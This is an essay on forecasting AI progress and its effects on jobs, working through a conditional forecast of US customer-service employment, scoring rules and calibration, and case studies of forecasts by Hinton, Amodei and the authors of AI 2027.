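A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon can attract money to pay for chips and researchers, which makes it arrive sooner. Suppose the chance of some level of AI by 2030 is 20% if nobody believes in it, and every ten percentage points of published probability attract enough investment to add two points. Then the chance after publishing a forecast p is g(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p, and the accurate forecast is 25%. If every ten points added five, the accurate forecast would be 40%. In both cases the feedback has an important effect on the accurate forecast, but it is too weak to make every possible forecast accurate.

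Moore's law is the usual example of a forecast that helped to fulfil itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and he later changed this to every two years. Chipmakers and their suppliers, who were trackers in Palacio-Vera's terms, planned around the trend because a company that makes a new generation of equipment needs its customers to be ready for it when it arrives. But the doubling also required ever smaller components to be physically possible, which did not depend on the forecast.

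In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies believed claims that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, and they laid enormous amounts of cable. Traffic was doubling roughly every year, so there were too few customers to pay for the cable, and many of the companies went bankrupt. The same could happen with AI investment. A confident forecast may get data centres built, but people will pay for AI's output only if it is useful to them.

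Lenders seem to want more than forecasts. Epoch AI found that most of those financing Anthropic's building programme insisted on a guarantor. OpenAI's revenue would probably have attracted investors even if nobody had published a timeline. It is therefore very hard to separate the effect of the forecasts from the effect of the progress they describe. The feedback is probably stronger for forecasts of spending than for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, because suppliers can build capacity based on spending forecasts.

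The claim that automation is inevitable, which Barnett and colleagues defend, could be self-fulfilling in another way. A developer that would hold back if its rivals did won't do so if it believes that none of them will. Forecasts of danger have the opposite effect if they lead companies to pause or governments to regulate. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so a forecaster has no good reason to adjust a timeline much either way.

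### Publishing a warning that people can check

Forecasters who only want to test their own judgement can seal a dated forecast and open it after the event. A sealed forecast is no use as a warning, because nobody can act on it. A warning should state what will happen if people don't act, what will happen if they do, and how the forecaster expects them to respond. The table gives an example with illustrative numbers.

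| Part of the warning | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome without action | If fewer than half of US hospitals install a certain repair by 31 March 2027, there is a 60% chance that attackers using AI will shut at least ten of them for a day or more by the end of that year |
| Expected response | There is a 70% chance that at least half will install it by then, compared with 20% if nobody published a warning |
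| Outcome with action | If at least half install it, the chance of the same event is 15% |

The overall forecast is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 15%, or about 29%. Without a warning it would have been 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 15%, or 51%. The forecaster therefore expects the warning to lower the probability by 22 points, and stating this in advance stops anyone from claiming more credit afterwards. The 60% should be at least as prominent as the 29%. If hospitals saw only the lower number, they might decide the danger had passed, and fewer would install the repair.

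The forecaster should also say who is likely to ignore the warning and what will probably happen to them. In this example, the forecast might be that attackers will shut down hospitals without the repair at least three times as often as similar hospitals with it. The comparison won't be perfect, since hospitals that ignore warnings may have other weaknesses or may be too small to interest attackers. But people can check the forecast even if most hospitals install the repair and few are shut down that year.

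## Writing the forecast with its conditions

The hospital warning gives a number for everything, including how many hospitals will respond to it. Forecasters disagree about whether to publish such numbers when there is little evidence for them.

### Whether to give a probability

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring experts' political predictions, thinks forecasters should nearly always give a number, because people can agree on a phrase while disagreeing about the odds. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the phrase, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

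Numerical forecasts also contain information that broad categories lose. Jeffrey Friedman, Tetlock and others took nearly 900,000 forecasts from a tournament on world politics and rounded them to a few categories, such as "likely" and "very unlikely". Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. A manager who refuses to estimate the chance of a strike still has to decide whether to stockpile parts, and either choice implies a rough estimate of that chance.

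The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped set up, asks for probabilities even on questions that nobody can settle for decades. In its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The estimates differ by a factor of about eight, a gap that phrases such as "a small risk" would have hidden, but they don't show which group is right. Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away, so a good record on next year's elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting 2100.

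The philosopher Gregor Betz, writing mainly about climate science, concludes that when scientists have no basis for probabilities, they should report only which possibilities are verified, which are refuted, and which are neither. A possibility is verified if someone has shown that it fits everything known about the subject, and refuted if it contradicts something known. Many are neither, because nobody has shown that they could happen or that they couldn't. Betz considers an invented probability of 5% worse than no number, because an official may multiply it by the cost of a flood and treat the result as a finding.

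Robert Lempert, a policy researcher at RAND, uses a method that lets planners compare plans before they agree on probabilities. The method tests a plan against thousands of simulated futures to find those in which it fails. Planners then ask how probable those futures would have to be before another plan became the better choice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also from RAND, takes a similar approach to AI. It compares AI planning with defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is.

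That comparison has a weakness, because defence planners can prepare for only a few of the many wars that could happen, and they leave out an invasion from Canada because they judge it improbable. Lempert's method handles this problem better, since people can often agree that a probability is above or below some threshold even when they can't agree on the probability itself.

Suppose a state could spend $10 million on retraining call-centre workers, which would save $100 million if a quarter of their jobs disappeared, and nothing otherwise. The scheme is worth the money if the chance of those job losses is above 10%. Two officials who put the chance at 19% and 32% can both approve the scheme while still disagreeing about the forecast. If the saving were only $35 million, the threshold would be 29%, which is between their estimates, so they would have to resolve the disagreement before deciding.

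Probabilities therefore suit decisions about how to divide limited money or effort, especially when similar decisions recur and someone can check the forecasts against what happened. Verified possibilities are enough to justify a precaution that takes little money or effort, or to test whether a plan would still work in a bad year. It is also more honest to rely on them for questions with no data and no similar cases. That doesn't apply to employment in a large occupation a few years from now, because the government counts those jobs every year.

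### What scenarios are for

Scenarios help people notice what a plan depends on. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five, each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one developer or many are in the lead. In the Plateau scenario, bigger models bring smaller and smaller gains, and companies take years to fit AI into complicated business processes. In Big AI, agents carry out long series of steps but still need people to supervise them. A call-centre company could test a ten-year office lease against both, and might find that it can afford the lease only in Plateau.

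The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast. The questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by similarity. They decided against giving each scenario a likelihood because they wanted policymakers to take every one seriously.

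An event that happens in three of the ten endings does not necessarily have a 30% chance of happening. The researchers left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, and they say this was "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That choice is reasonable for a set of exercises, but it means the endings are not a representative sample of possible futures. The Centre does make some judgements of likelihood, since one of its main conclusions is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely".

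*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is somewhere between a scenario and a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others. In their story, a fictional company automates its programming early in 2027, then its research, and has AI far beyond human ability by the end of that year. In one ending the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other its developers slow down and keep control. The writers call the story their best guess at how such a future might unfold, and say they were aiming for accuracy and not recommending either ending.

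Many readers took the title as a prediction that such AI would probably arrive in 2027. The writers later explained that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecast's most likely year can come before its median. If someone gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 11% to 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years, 2027 is the most likely year. But the chance of the event happening by the end of 2027 is only 25%, and the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%.

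Kokotajlo and Lifland were also among the 20 experts who commented on the Centre's scenarios, so where the two works agree, they don't count as two independent opinions.

People sometimes judge a detailed story more probable than a bare one, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first, but the typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension.

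Each group saw only one version, so this result can't come from people comparing the two and taking the shorter one to mean "a suspension without an invasion", as critics of such experiments have suggested. More likely, the invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, and an event with a reason is easier to imagine. *AI 2027* supplies reasons like this throughout, which makes it useful for learning what a fast transition might involve, but risky as a guide to how likely one is.

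*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends connecting forecasts and scenarios through conditional questions, because officials can't tell from a probability of 20% alone whether their actions would change it. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a site where volunteers forecast AI's effects on work, includes some of these questions. In October 2026, the median forecast there was that US employment would be 3.3% lower in 2035 than in 2025, but only 0.8% lower if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. For 2030, the median declines were 0.7% and 0.5%. If these forecasters are right, knowing whether AI progress will stall would help someone plan for 2035 but hardly for 2030.

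### Stating an outcome that people can check

We can illustrate the rest of the method by forecasting whether US employment of customer service representatives will be at least 25% lower in 2030 than in 2025. These workers answer questions, take orders and handle complaints, mostly by phone.

The question is ambiguous because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes two figures for the 2025 level. Its career guide page, *Customer Service Representatives*, gives 2,666,000 jobs. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which reports a survey of employers, gives 2,595,750 for May 2025, because the survey leaves out the self-employed and some other workers. Comparing the career guide's figure for 2025 with a survey figure for 2030 would show a 2.6% fall even if no jobs had been lost. The employer survey is the better choice for both years, since it comes out annually and uses the same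 method each time. The threshold is then 75% of 2,595,750, or about 1,946,810 jobs.

Sudden changes show up slowly in the survey's estimates, because each estimate combines six rounds of answers collected over three years. Suppose employment stayed level until May 2029 and then fell steadily by 30% in a year. The latest round would show the full 30% fall, the one before it 15%, and the other four none. If all six counted equally, the published fall would be 7.5%. In practice the published fall would probably be larger, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics updates each workplace's total headcount, but a collapse in early 2030 could still come too late to affect the result, so the question is mainly about what happens by 2029.

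The definition of the job may also change. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Input Requested by the SOC Policy Committee* (2024), the government expects to publish a new classification of occupations in spring 2027. If the new classification moves chat agents into another category, the count could fall without anyone losing work. The forecast should state in advance how it will be judged if that happens.

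### Listing the conditions and their evidence

The main route to a fall of 25% has four steps, each conditional on the ones before it. First, by the end of 2027, AI can handle inquiries that take up at least half of representatives' time, without a person and about as well as representatives do. Second, AI costs less than staff for most employers. Third, by the middle of 2029, employers with at least half of the jobs use AI this way, which removes at least a quarter of all the work (half of the work at employers with half of the jobs). Fourth, this reduction lowers the survey's count for May 2030 by at least 25%.

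The evidence for the first condition is strong. Customer service has the second-highest observed exposure of any occupation in Anthropic's data on Claude use, and companies increasingly give Claude the job's main tasks through their own software. TechInformed reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics also puts the job in its highest category of exposure.

Companies' own results are impressive but harder to interpret. Nicastro reports in *AI Will Eliminate Nearly Half of All Customer Service Jobs by 2030* that AI resolves 90% of inquiries from travellers at Heathrow Airport and is involved in 96% of inquiries at Anthropic. "Involved in" could mean that the AI only passed the customer to the right department. Airports get many short questions, such as where to find a gate, so the 90% of inquiries that AI resolves may have taken up much less than 90% of the time staff spent on inquiries. Companies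 with poor results also have little reason to publicise them.

Whether AI saves money depends on wages. The median representative earned $21.53 an hour in May 2025, so a ten-minute inquiry costs $3.59 in pay. If AI resolves 70% of inquiries, it saves money as long as each attempt, including any checking, costs less than 70% of that pay, or $2.51. A text conversation with a language model usually costs far less. Mistakes are the bigger expense. In 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. A year later Klarna was hiring people again, and its chief executive admitted that it had put too much weight on cost and quality had suffered.

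The third condition is difficult to meet because the jobs are spread across many industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists the five largest employers as retail (15%), insurance (12%), business support services (8%), professional and technical services (7%) and wholesale trade (6%). Together they have 48% of the jobs, so if all five halved their representatives and no other industry cut any, the total would fall by 24%, just short of the threshold. The Bureau also expects some companies to keep their own service centres as a selling point, especially for complicated matters such as confirming what an insurance policy covers. The change should come sooner in retail, where, according to CX Dive, the work takes less expertise.

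The fourth condition doesn't require mass dismissals. The Bureau projects about 289,500 openings a year for representatives, all of them to replace people who leave. If employers filled none of these openings, the workforce would shrink by a quarter in less than two and a half years. Growing demand would make the decline smaller. If AI takes over 25% of the work but easier service leads customers to ask 10% more questions, the work left for people is 0.75 × 1.1, or 82.5% of what it was, and employment falls by only 17.5%. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told CX Dive that AI is also creating new kinds of jobs in customer service. Whether these jobs slow the fall in the count of representatives depends on how the government classifies them.

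The table gives two sets of probabilities, one cautious and one bolder. All eight values are assumed. The evidence makes some values more reasonable than others, but nobody can derive a figure such as 0.7 from it.

| Condition, given the ones above it | Cautious | Bolder |
|---|---|---|
| AI can handle half of the work by the end of 2027 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| It costs less than staff for most employers | 0.7 | 0.8 |
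| Employers with half of the jobs use it that way by mid-2029 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The May 2030 count is at least 25% lower | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| All four | 19% | 32% |

### Why the product tends to come out too low

Each number in the second column is at most ten points higher than the corresponding number in the first, and most people would find it hard to justify choosing 0.7 over 0.8. Yet the product of the second column is 1.7 times that of the first. Small errors in the same direction compound when the numbers are multiplied, and there are reasons to expect these errors to make the result too low.

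The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was an article from August 2015 in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each, Trump's chance of clearing all six was about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but Silver later criticised his own reasoning. The fault was using 50% for every hurdle. A candidate who has survived heavy scrutiny and won early primaries is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the next hurdle should be well above 50%.

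The same applies to customer service. The third condition matters only if the first two have come true. In that case AI already handles half of the work at lower cost, and managers have probably watched a competitor save money with it. A forecaster who gives the third condition 0.6 may instead be picturing today's AI and today's cautious managers. It is hard to imagine the changed situation properly, so people tend to give a probability too close to the unconditional one.

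Dividing a condition into smaller ones makes this worse, because people are reluctant to give anything a probability of 0.99. Someone who would give the third condition 0.8 as a whole might split it into budget, software, staff training, legal approval and customer acceptance, and give each 0.9. The product is 0.59. Listing obstacles therefore makes a chain of events seem too unlikely, whereas a good story about the same events makes them seem too likely.

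A chain of conditions also omits every other route to the outcome. Employers could move the work abroad, as Blinder thought they could in 2007, or a recession could close shops. Self-service apps, which don't depend on language models, have already reduced the need for representatives. The outcome could also happen when a condition is narrowly missed. If AI handled only 40% of the work at employers with 70% of the jobs, the first condition would fail, but total work would still shrink by 28%.

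The repair is to estimate the probability of the outcome if the chain breaks. With the cautious numbers, the first three conditions all hold with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 38%. Suppose the chance of a 25% fall is 10% in the remaining 62% of cases, which is another assumption. The total is then

0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.1 = 25%

With the less cautious numbers, it is 37%. The omitted routes add six percentage points to the cautious estimate of 19%, an increase of nearly a third.

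Forecasters can check an estimate by writing a chain of conditions for the opposite outcome. Someone who thinks employment will stay above the threshold could list growing demand, slow managers and customers who insist on a human voice, multiply the probabilities, and get perhaps 20%. One of the two outcomes has to happen, so the two estimates should add up to 100%. If they add up to 39%, the method has failed to account for the other 61%.

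### Checking against other estimates

A direct estimate starts from the number of jobs and leaves out the steps. A fall of 25% over five years requires an average fall of 5.6% a year. *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, a Bloomberg story in the Daily Herald, reports that employment of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be 22% lower by May 2030, close to the 25% threshold.

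Official and commercial forecasters disagree widely about what comes next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a loss of 141,800 jobs, or 5%, over the decade to 2035, hardly more than the employer survey showed being lost in one year. The bureau says that it generally adjusts its projections for AI conservatively, where there is convincing evidence of a change, and that the uncertainty is very high. So its 5% is probably too low if AI spreads fast.

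At the other extreme, Forrester predicts that 49% of customer service jobs will be lost to AI by 2030. Jobs would have to fall by more than 12% a year from 2025, about two and a half times the latest annual fall. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* describes the underlying study as a detailed analysis of the US customer service labour market. Nicastro supports the prediction with results from Heathrow and other companies, and calls displacement "the current operating reality". But those results are shares of inquiries automated, and a company can automate most of its inquiries while its staff spend longer on the rest.

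A forecaster might expect an average fall of 4% a year, a little below the latest figure because more ordinary years tend to follow unusually bad ones. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, the chance that the average fall exceeds 5.6% a year is about 26%. The 4% and the 2.5 points are assumptions, but they are about something the government measures.

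The forecaster can estimate a base rate from the 18 occupations that the Bureau, in November 2024, said it had reason to expect AI to affect. A fall of 25% in five years is equivalent to 16% in three. According to the Daily Herald, credit authorisers and clerks fell by 26.2% from May 2022 to May 2025, and broadcast announcers by 20.8%. The next largest fall was 13.2%, so two of the 18 occupations, or 11%, declined fast enough. The sample is small. The rate may be too high if the Bureau picked some occupations because they were already shrinking, or too low because AI was far weaker during most of those three years than it is now.

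Metaculus has no forecast for customer service representatives. The nearest occupation it covers is sales representatives for services. Its forecasters' median for 2030 is a 3.9% fall in employment, and they give a 25% chance of a fall greater than 14.1%. Fitting a bell curve to those two figures gives about an 8% chance of a fall of 25% or more. The chance should be well above that for customer service, since AI already does more of the work there and employment is falling. One forecaster's comment on Metaculus recalls that jobs in photographic processing halved between 2010 and 2015, but customers had stopped using film, whereas they still have questions and complaints for customer service to handle.

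The base rates of 8% and 11% are a reason to distrust the bolder chain's 37%, but they don't justify a forecast as low as 11%, because representatives' jobs are already disappearing at nearly the required pace. The direct estimate of 26% and the repaired cautious chain both put the probability at about 25%. The same person chose the assumptions for both, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, but 25% is a defensible forecast.

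### The finished forecast

> There is a 25% probability that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey for May 2030 will show 1,946,810 or fewer customer service representatives in the United States, at least 25% below its May 2025 figure of 2,595,750. The probability is 50% if AI can handle half of their work by the end of 2027, costs less than staff for most employers, and is used for that work by mid-2029 by employers with half of the jobs. If any of these conditions fails, the probability is 10%. The most likely result is a fall of about 18%. The forecast is void if the government changes the definition of the occupation and publishes no comparable figure.

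The 18% comes from 4% a year for five years. It belongs in the forecast because a reader who saw only the 25% might think the forecaster expects little to happen.

A forecaster should also decide in advance what would change the probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends triggers that anyone can observe, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks. The new probabilities in this table are assumed, like the original ones.

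| Event | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| The survey for May 2026 shows a fall of 8% or more | Raise to about 45%, since 5% a year would then be enough |
| The same survey shows a fall of 2% or less | Lower to about 12%, since it would then take 6.5% a year |
| The Bureau's next projections, due in 2027, show a fall of 15% or more by 2035 | Raise by about 5 points, because the Bureau adjusts for AI only on convincing evidence |
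| Congress requires companies to let customers speak to a person | Lower to about 15%, depending on the exceptions |
| Several large employers rehire staff whom they had replaced with AI | Lower the second condition and recalculate |
| The new classification splits the occupation or merges it with another | Keep the probability and restate the threshold, if comparable figures exist |

The table leaves out new AI models with better benchmark scores because the forecast already gives the first condition a probability of 0.9, and raising that to certainty would add less than two percentage points to the overall probability. News about what employers do with AI matters far more. Each revision should include its date and reason, and earlier versions should remain available to readers.

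## Judging a forecast that turned out wrong

Suppose the government's survey for May 2030 shows that a third of US customer service jobs have disappeared. A forecaster who saw only a one-in-four chance of a fall of 25% or more will look wrong, and will probably have an explanation. There is nothing to correct if the forecaster reasoned well and was unlucky, but if one step of the argument was mistaken, the same mistake will probably make other forecasts worse.

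A well-reasoned forecast can miss for any of these reasons:

- *A stated condition failed.* If the government redefines the occupation and publishes no comparable figure, the forecast is void, provided the forecaster wrote this down beforehand.
- *People acted on the warning.* Hospitals that repair their computers after an alarming forecast may prevent the attacks.
- *The less likely outcome happened.* Events with a 25% chance happen one time in four.
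- *Nobody could have known the decisive fact.* A new virus that closed offices in 2029 would be an example, although forecasters know that such shocks happen now and then and can allow for them.

Other forecasts fail because a step in the argument was wrong. For example, AI may have answered customers well in tests but badly in practice, or managers may have moved faster than the forecaster expected.

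### What one miss can prove

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 40%, and it doesn't happen, the first scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the second 0.4² = 0.16.

The first forecaster gave the failure a 10% chance and the second gave it 60%, so the result favours the second by six to one, the ratio of those chances. Someone who had trusted both forecasts equally should now trust the second six times as much as the first. But someone who had trusted the first ten times as much, because of that forecaster's long and excellent record, should still favour it by ten to six.

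The miss doesn't prove that 90% was the wrong number, or that the second forecaster had good reasons for saying 40%, which could have been a guess. Scores become more informative over many events. If the true chance is 90% each time, a forecaster who always says 90% will average 0.09, while one who always says 40% will average 0.34, despite scoring better whenever the event doesn't happen.

### Calibration over many forecasts

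To check calibration, a judge groups forecasts by their stated probability and counts how many events happened. Of twenty events given a 90% chance, about eighteen should happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would still see three or more failures in about a third of such groups, so three failures are no cause for concern. Five or more would occur only about 4% of the time and would suggest overconfidence.

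These figures assume that the events are independent. Twenty forecasts about twenty AI benchmarks might all fail because of one new training method, in which case they would be closer to a single test than to twenty.

Even when forecasts don't affect the outcome, good calibration alone doesn't make them useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Another forecaster might say 50% on half of the days and 10% on the rest, with rain falling at those rates. Both are equally well calibrated, but the second has a better average Brier score, 0.17 rather than 0.21, because the forecasts distinguish wetter days from drier ones.

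Judges can't yet do this for forecasts of artificial general intelligence because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, hardly any have come due. There are records for shorter forecasts, such as those in the annual State of AI Report, which makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Few commentators publish their misses at all, but this record can't show calibration without a probability for each prediction. A hit rate of 48% would be very poor if the writers had been 90% sure of each prediction, but good if they had chosen bold predictions and given each an even chance.

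### How experts explain their misses

The best evidence on how people explain failed forecasts comes from Tetlock's study of political experts, published as a book in 2005. He recruited 284 people who analysed politics and economics for a living. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, they rated from 0 to 10 three possible outcomes of an event, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* says the project collected about 28,000 predictions. The average expert did about as well as random guessing.

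In one part of the study, Tetlock asked experts how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. From these answers he could calculate how much the result should change their confidence. When he questioned them again after the outcome was known, experts whose forecasts had failed had changed their minds much less than their earlier answers required. They also agreed more strongly with a series of excuses.

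One excuse experts gave for wrong forecasts was that they had been almost right. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would still be in power five years later. They could point out that hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, and argue that it nearly succeeded. Another excuse was that only the timing was wrong. Someone who had expected Canada to break up could say that Quebec would still leave eventually, especially after 49.4% of its voters voted for sovereignty in 1995. Experts also blamed outside shocks that they said no theory of politics could be expected to include.

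Any of these excuses may be true. The plotters in Moscow might have won if they had planned better. But experts used such arguments mainly to explain why their forecasts had failed. Those whose forecasts had come true rarely said that a slightly different coup would have proved them wrong. Tetlock subtitled a 1998 article on the subject "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right".

### Tests for a good reason

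We can turn this asymmetry into five tests of an excuse. The most important is whether the forecaster wrote the condition down before the result. Suppose someone forecasts an event at 90%, it fails, and they blame a recession. If there was a 30% chance of a recession, and the event had only a 50% chance during one, the overall forecast should have been

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%

The forecaster could honestly have published an unconditional 78%, or 90% conditional on no recession. A forecaster who publishes an unconditional 90% and brings up the recession later is claiming credit for a bold forecast without accepting the risk of being wrong. The recession may have caused the failure, but leaving it out of the forecast was still an error.

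We should also be able to check the condition without looking at the forecast's outcome. Anyone can look up whether there was a recession, but "the market wasn't ready" is much harder to check, because often the only evidence is that the product didn't sell. The cause must be large enough to explain the miss. A two-week pause in training can explain why a model came out in September instead of August, but not why it came out two years late.

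A judge can then ask whether the forecaster would have mentioned the same factor if the forecast had come true. Someone who blames a failed forecast on a recession should be willing to say that a successful one depended partly on there being no recession.

Finally, forecasters should make the same allowance for rivals as for themselves. Someone who says "only the timing was off" about their own prediction of rapid progress can't treat a sceptic's missed date as proof that scepticism is foolish. Judges can apply this rule to themselves by saying in advance what would change their verdict. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 series of essays that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

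### Hinton on radiologists

In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He then added, "It might be 10 years", according to a doctor writing in The New Republic. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy* leaves those words out, so its readers would think the deadline was 2021. The longer deadline is fairer, but it has now passed too.

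Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in the past decade. In May 2026, 7,469 vacancies were advertised, and average pay in 2025 was $571,000. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, point to a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. This is weaker evidence against Hinton's forecast, because technicians operate the scanners and he was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

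The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was partly right. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that a 2017 model could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But a model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. Most models also look for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Models may be getting broader, since Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) reports that *Science* has published work on a general-purpose imaging model from Alibaba.

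The inference from diagnosis to jobs was more clearly wrong. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Reading images was also only part of the job. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that it took up 36% of radiologists' time, and the rest went to tasks such as supervising scans and advising other doctors.

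If AI took over all the reading, 64% of the work would remain. If the number of scans then rose by 60% and the remaining work grew at the same rate, hospitals would need 102% of the radiologists they had before (0.64 × 1.6). Mousa reports that imaging per insured American did grow by 60% from 2000 to 2008, as digital systems replaced film and results came back faster. One reader objects that the 2012 study covered only hospital staff, and that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read images. Reading would make up far more than 36% of their work, so AI would be a greater threat to them.

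This evidence was also available when Hinton spoke, so the problems with his forecast could have been known at the time. The study of radiologists' time was already several years old, and imaging had been growing for several years. A large study of mammograms from 1998 to 2002 had also been out for several years. In that study, clinics that used computer-aided detection performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers.

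In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong on timing but not direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. His original words did not include the restriction to image analysis, and with it his advice no longer follows, because people who mostly do other work still need training. He would hardly have added the restriction if radiologists' jobs had disappeared by 2021. His claim about timing would be easier to test with a new date, but Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities* (2026) reports only that he expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

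Hinton's account in June 2026 was much better. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him as saying that his prediction was "way early". He had not expected cheaper readings to lead to more scans, and he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who only interpreted images. Both were errors in his argument, and he now describes them that way. Anyone making a similar forecast about another profession could check both points in advance.

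The doctor in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. But this can't excuse the forecast. Fewer trainees would make radiologists scarce only if hospitals still needed them, and Hinton thought they wouldn't. In any case, US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, and thinks their survival should give us more confidence that AI will not displace people in general. One case is weak evidence for that, and radiologists have legal protection that most workers lack. Their experience is therefore a better guide to the future of pharmacists than of people who write advertisements.

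### Amodei on AI-written code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He said it might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

The twelve-month statement used "may", so it claimed only a possibility and can't really turn out wrong. The other was a forecast with a deadline of September 2025, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, or whether code that programmers later discarded would count. A listener would naturally have taken him to mean code in general.

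In October 2025 Amodei said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. This is hard to accept without qualification, because Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. Both statements could be true if he was counting differently, for example by including discarded code or describing only some teams. But if Anthropic had only passed 80% by May 2026, the rest of the world was almost certainly well below 90% in September 2025.

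Amodei also restricted the forecast to Anthropic and its partners only after the deadline, and only those companies have the records to check the narrower claim. If programmers everywhere had reached 90%, he is unlikely to have said that he meant only a few firms. The explanation therefore fails the tests. He was mainly wrong about how fast use would spread from the companies most eager to adopt AI to everyone else.

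People who dismissed the forecast as absurd were also mistaken. According to Anthropic, Claude's share of its merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025. Someone who expected it to reach 20% by May 2026 would have been at least 60 percentage points too low. However, Claude's share of the code is not its share of programmers' work, because AI has raised the output of code far more than the output of finished software.

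### The grading of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-writers graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They estimate that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. At that pace, an event the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take about 32 months and arrive in December 2027. Events placed at the end of 2027 would slip to mid-2029.

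The scores varied a great deal from one measure to another:

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | Rise from 72% to 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue by the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Top AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

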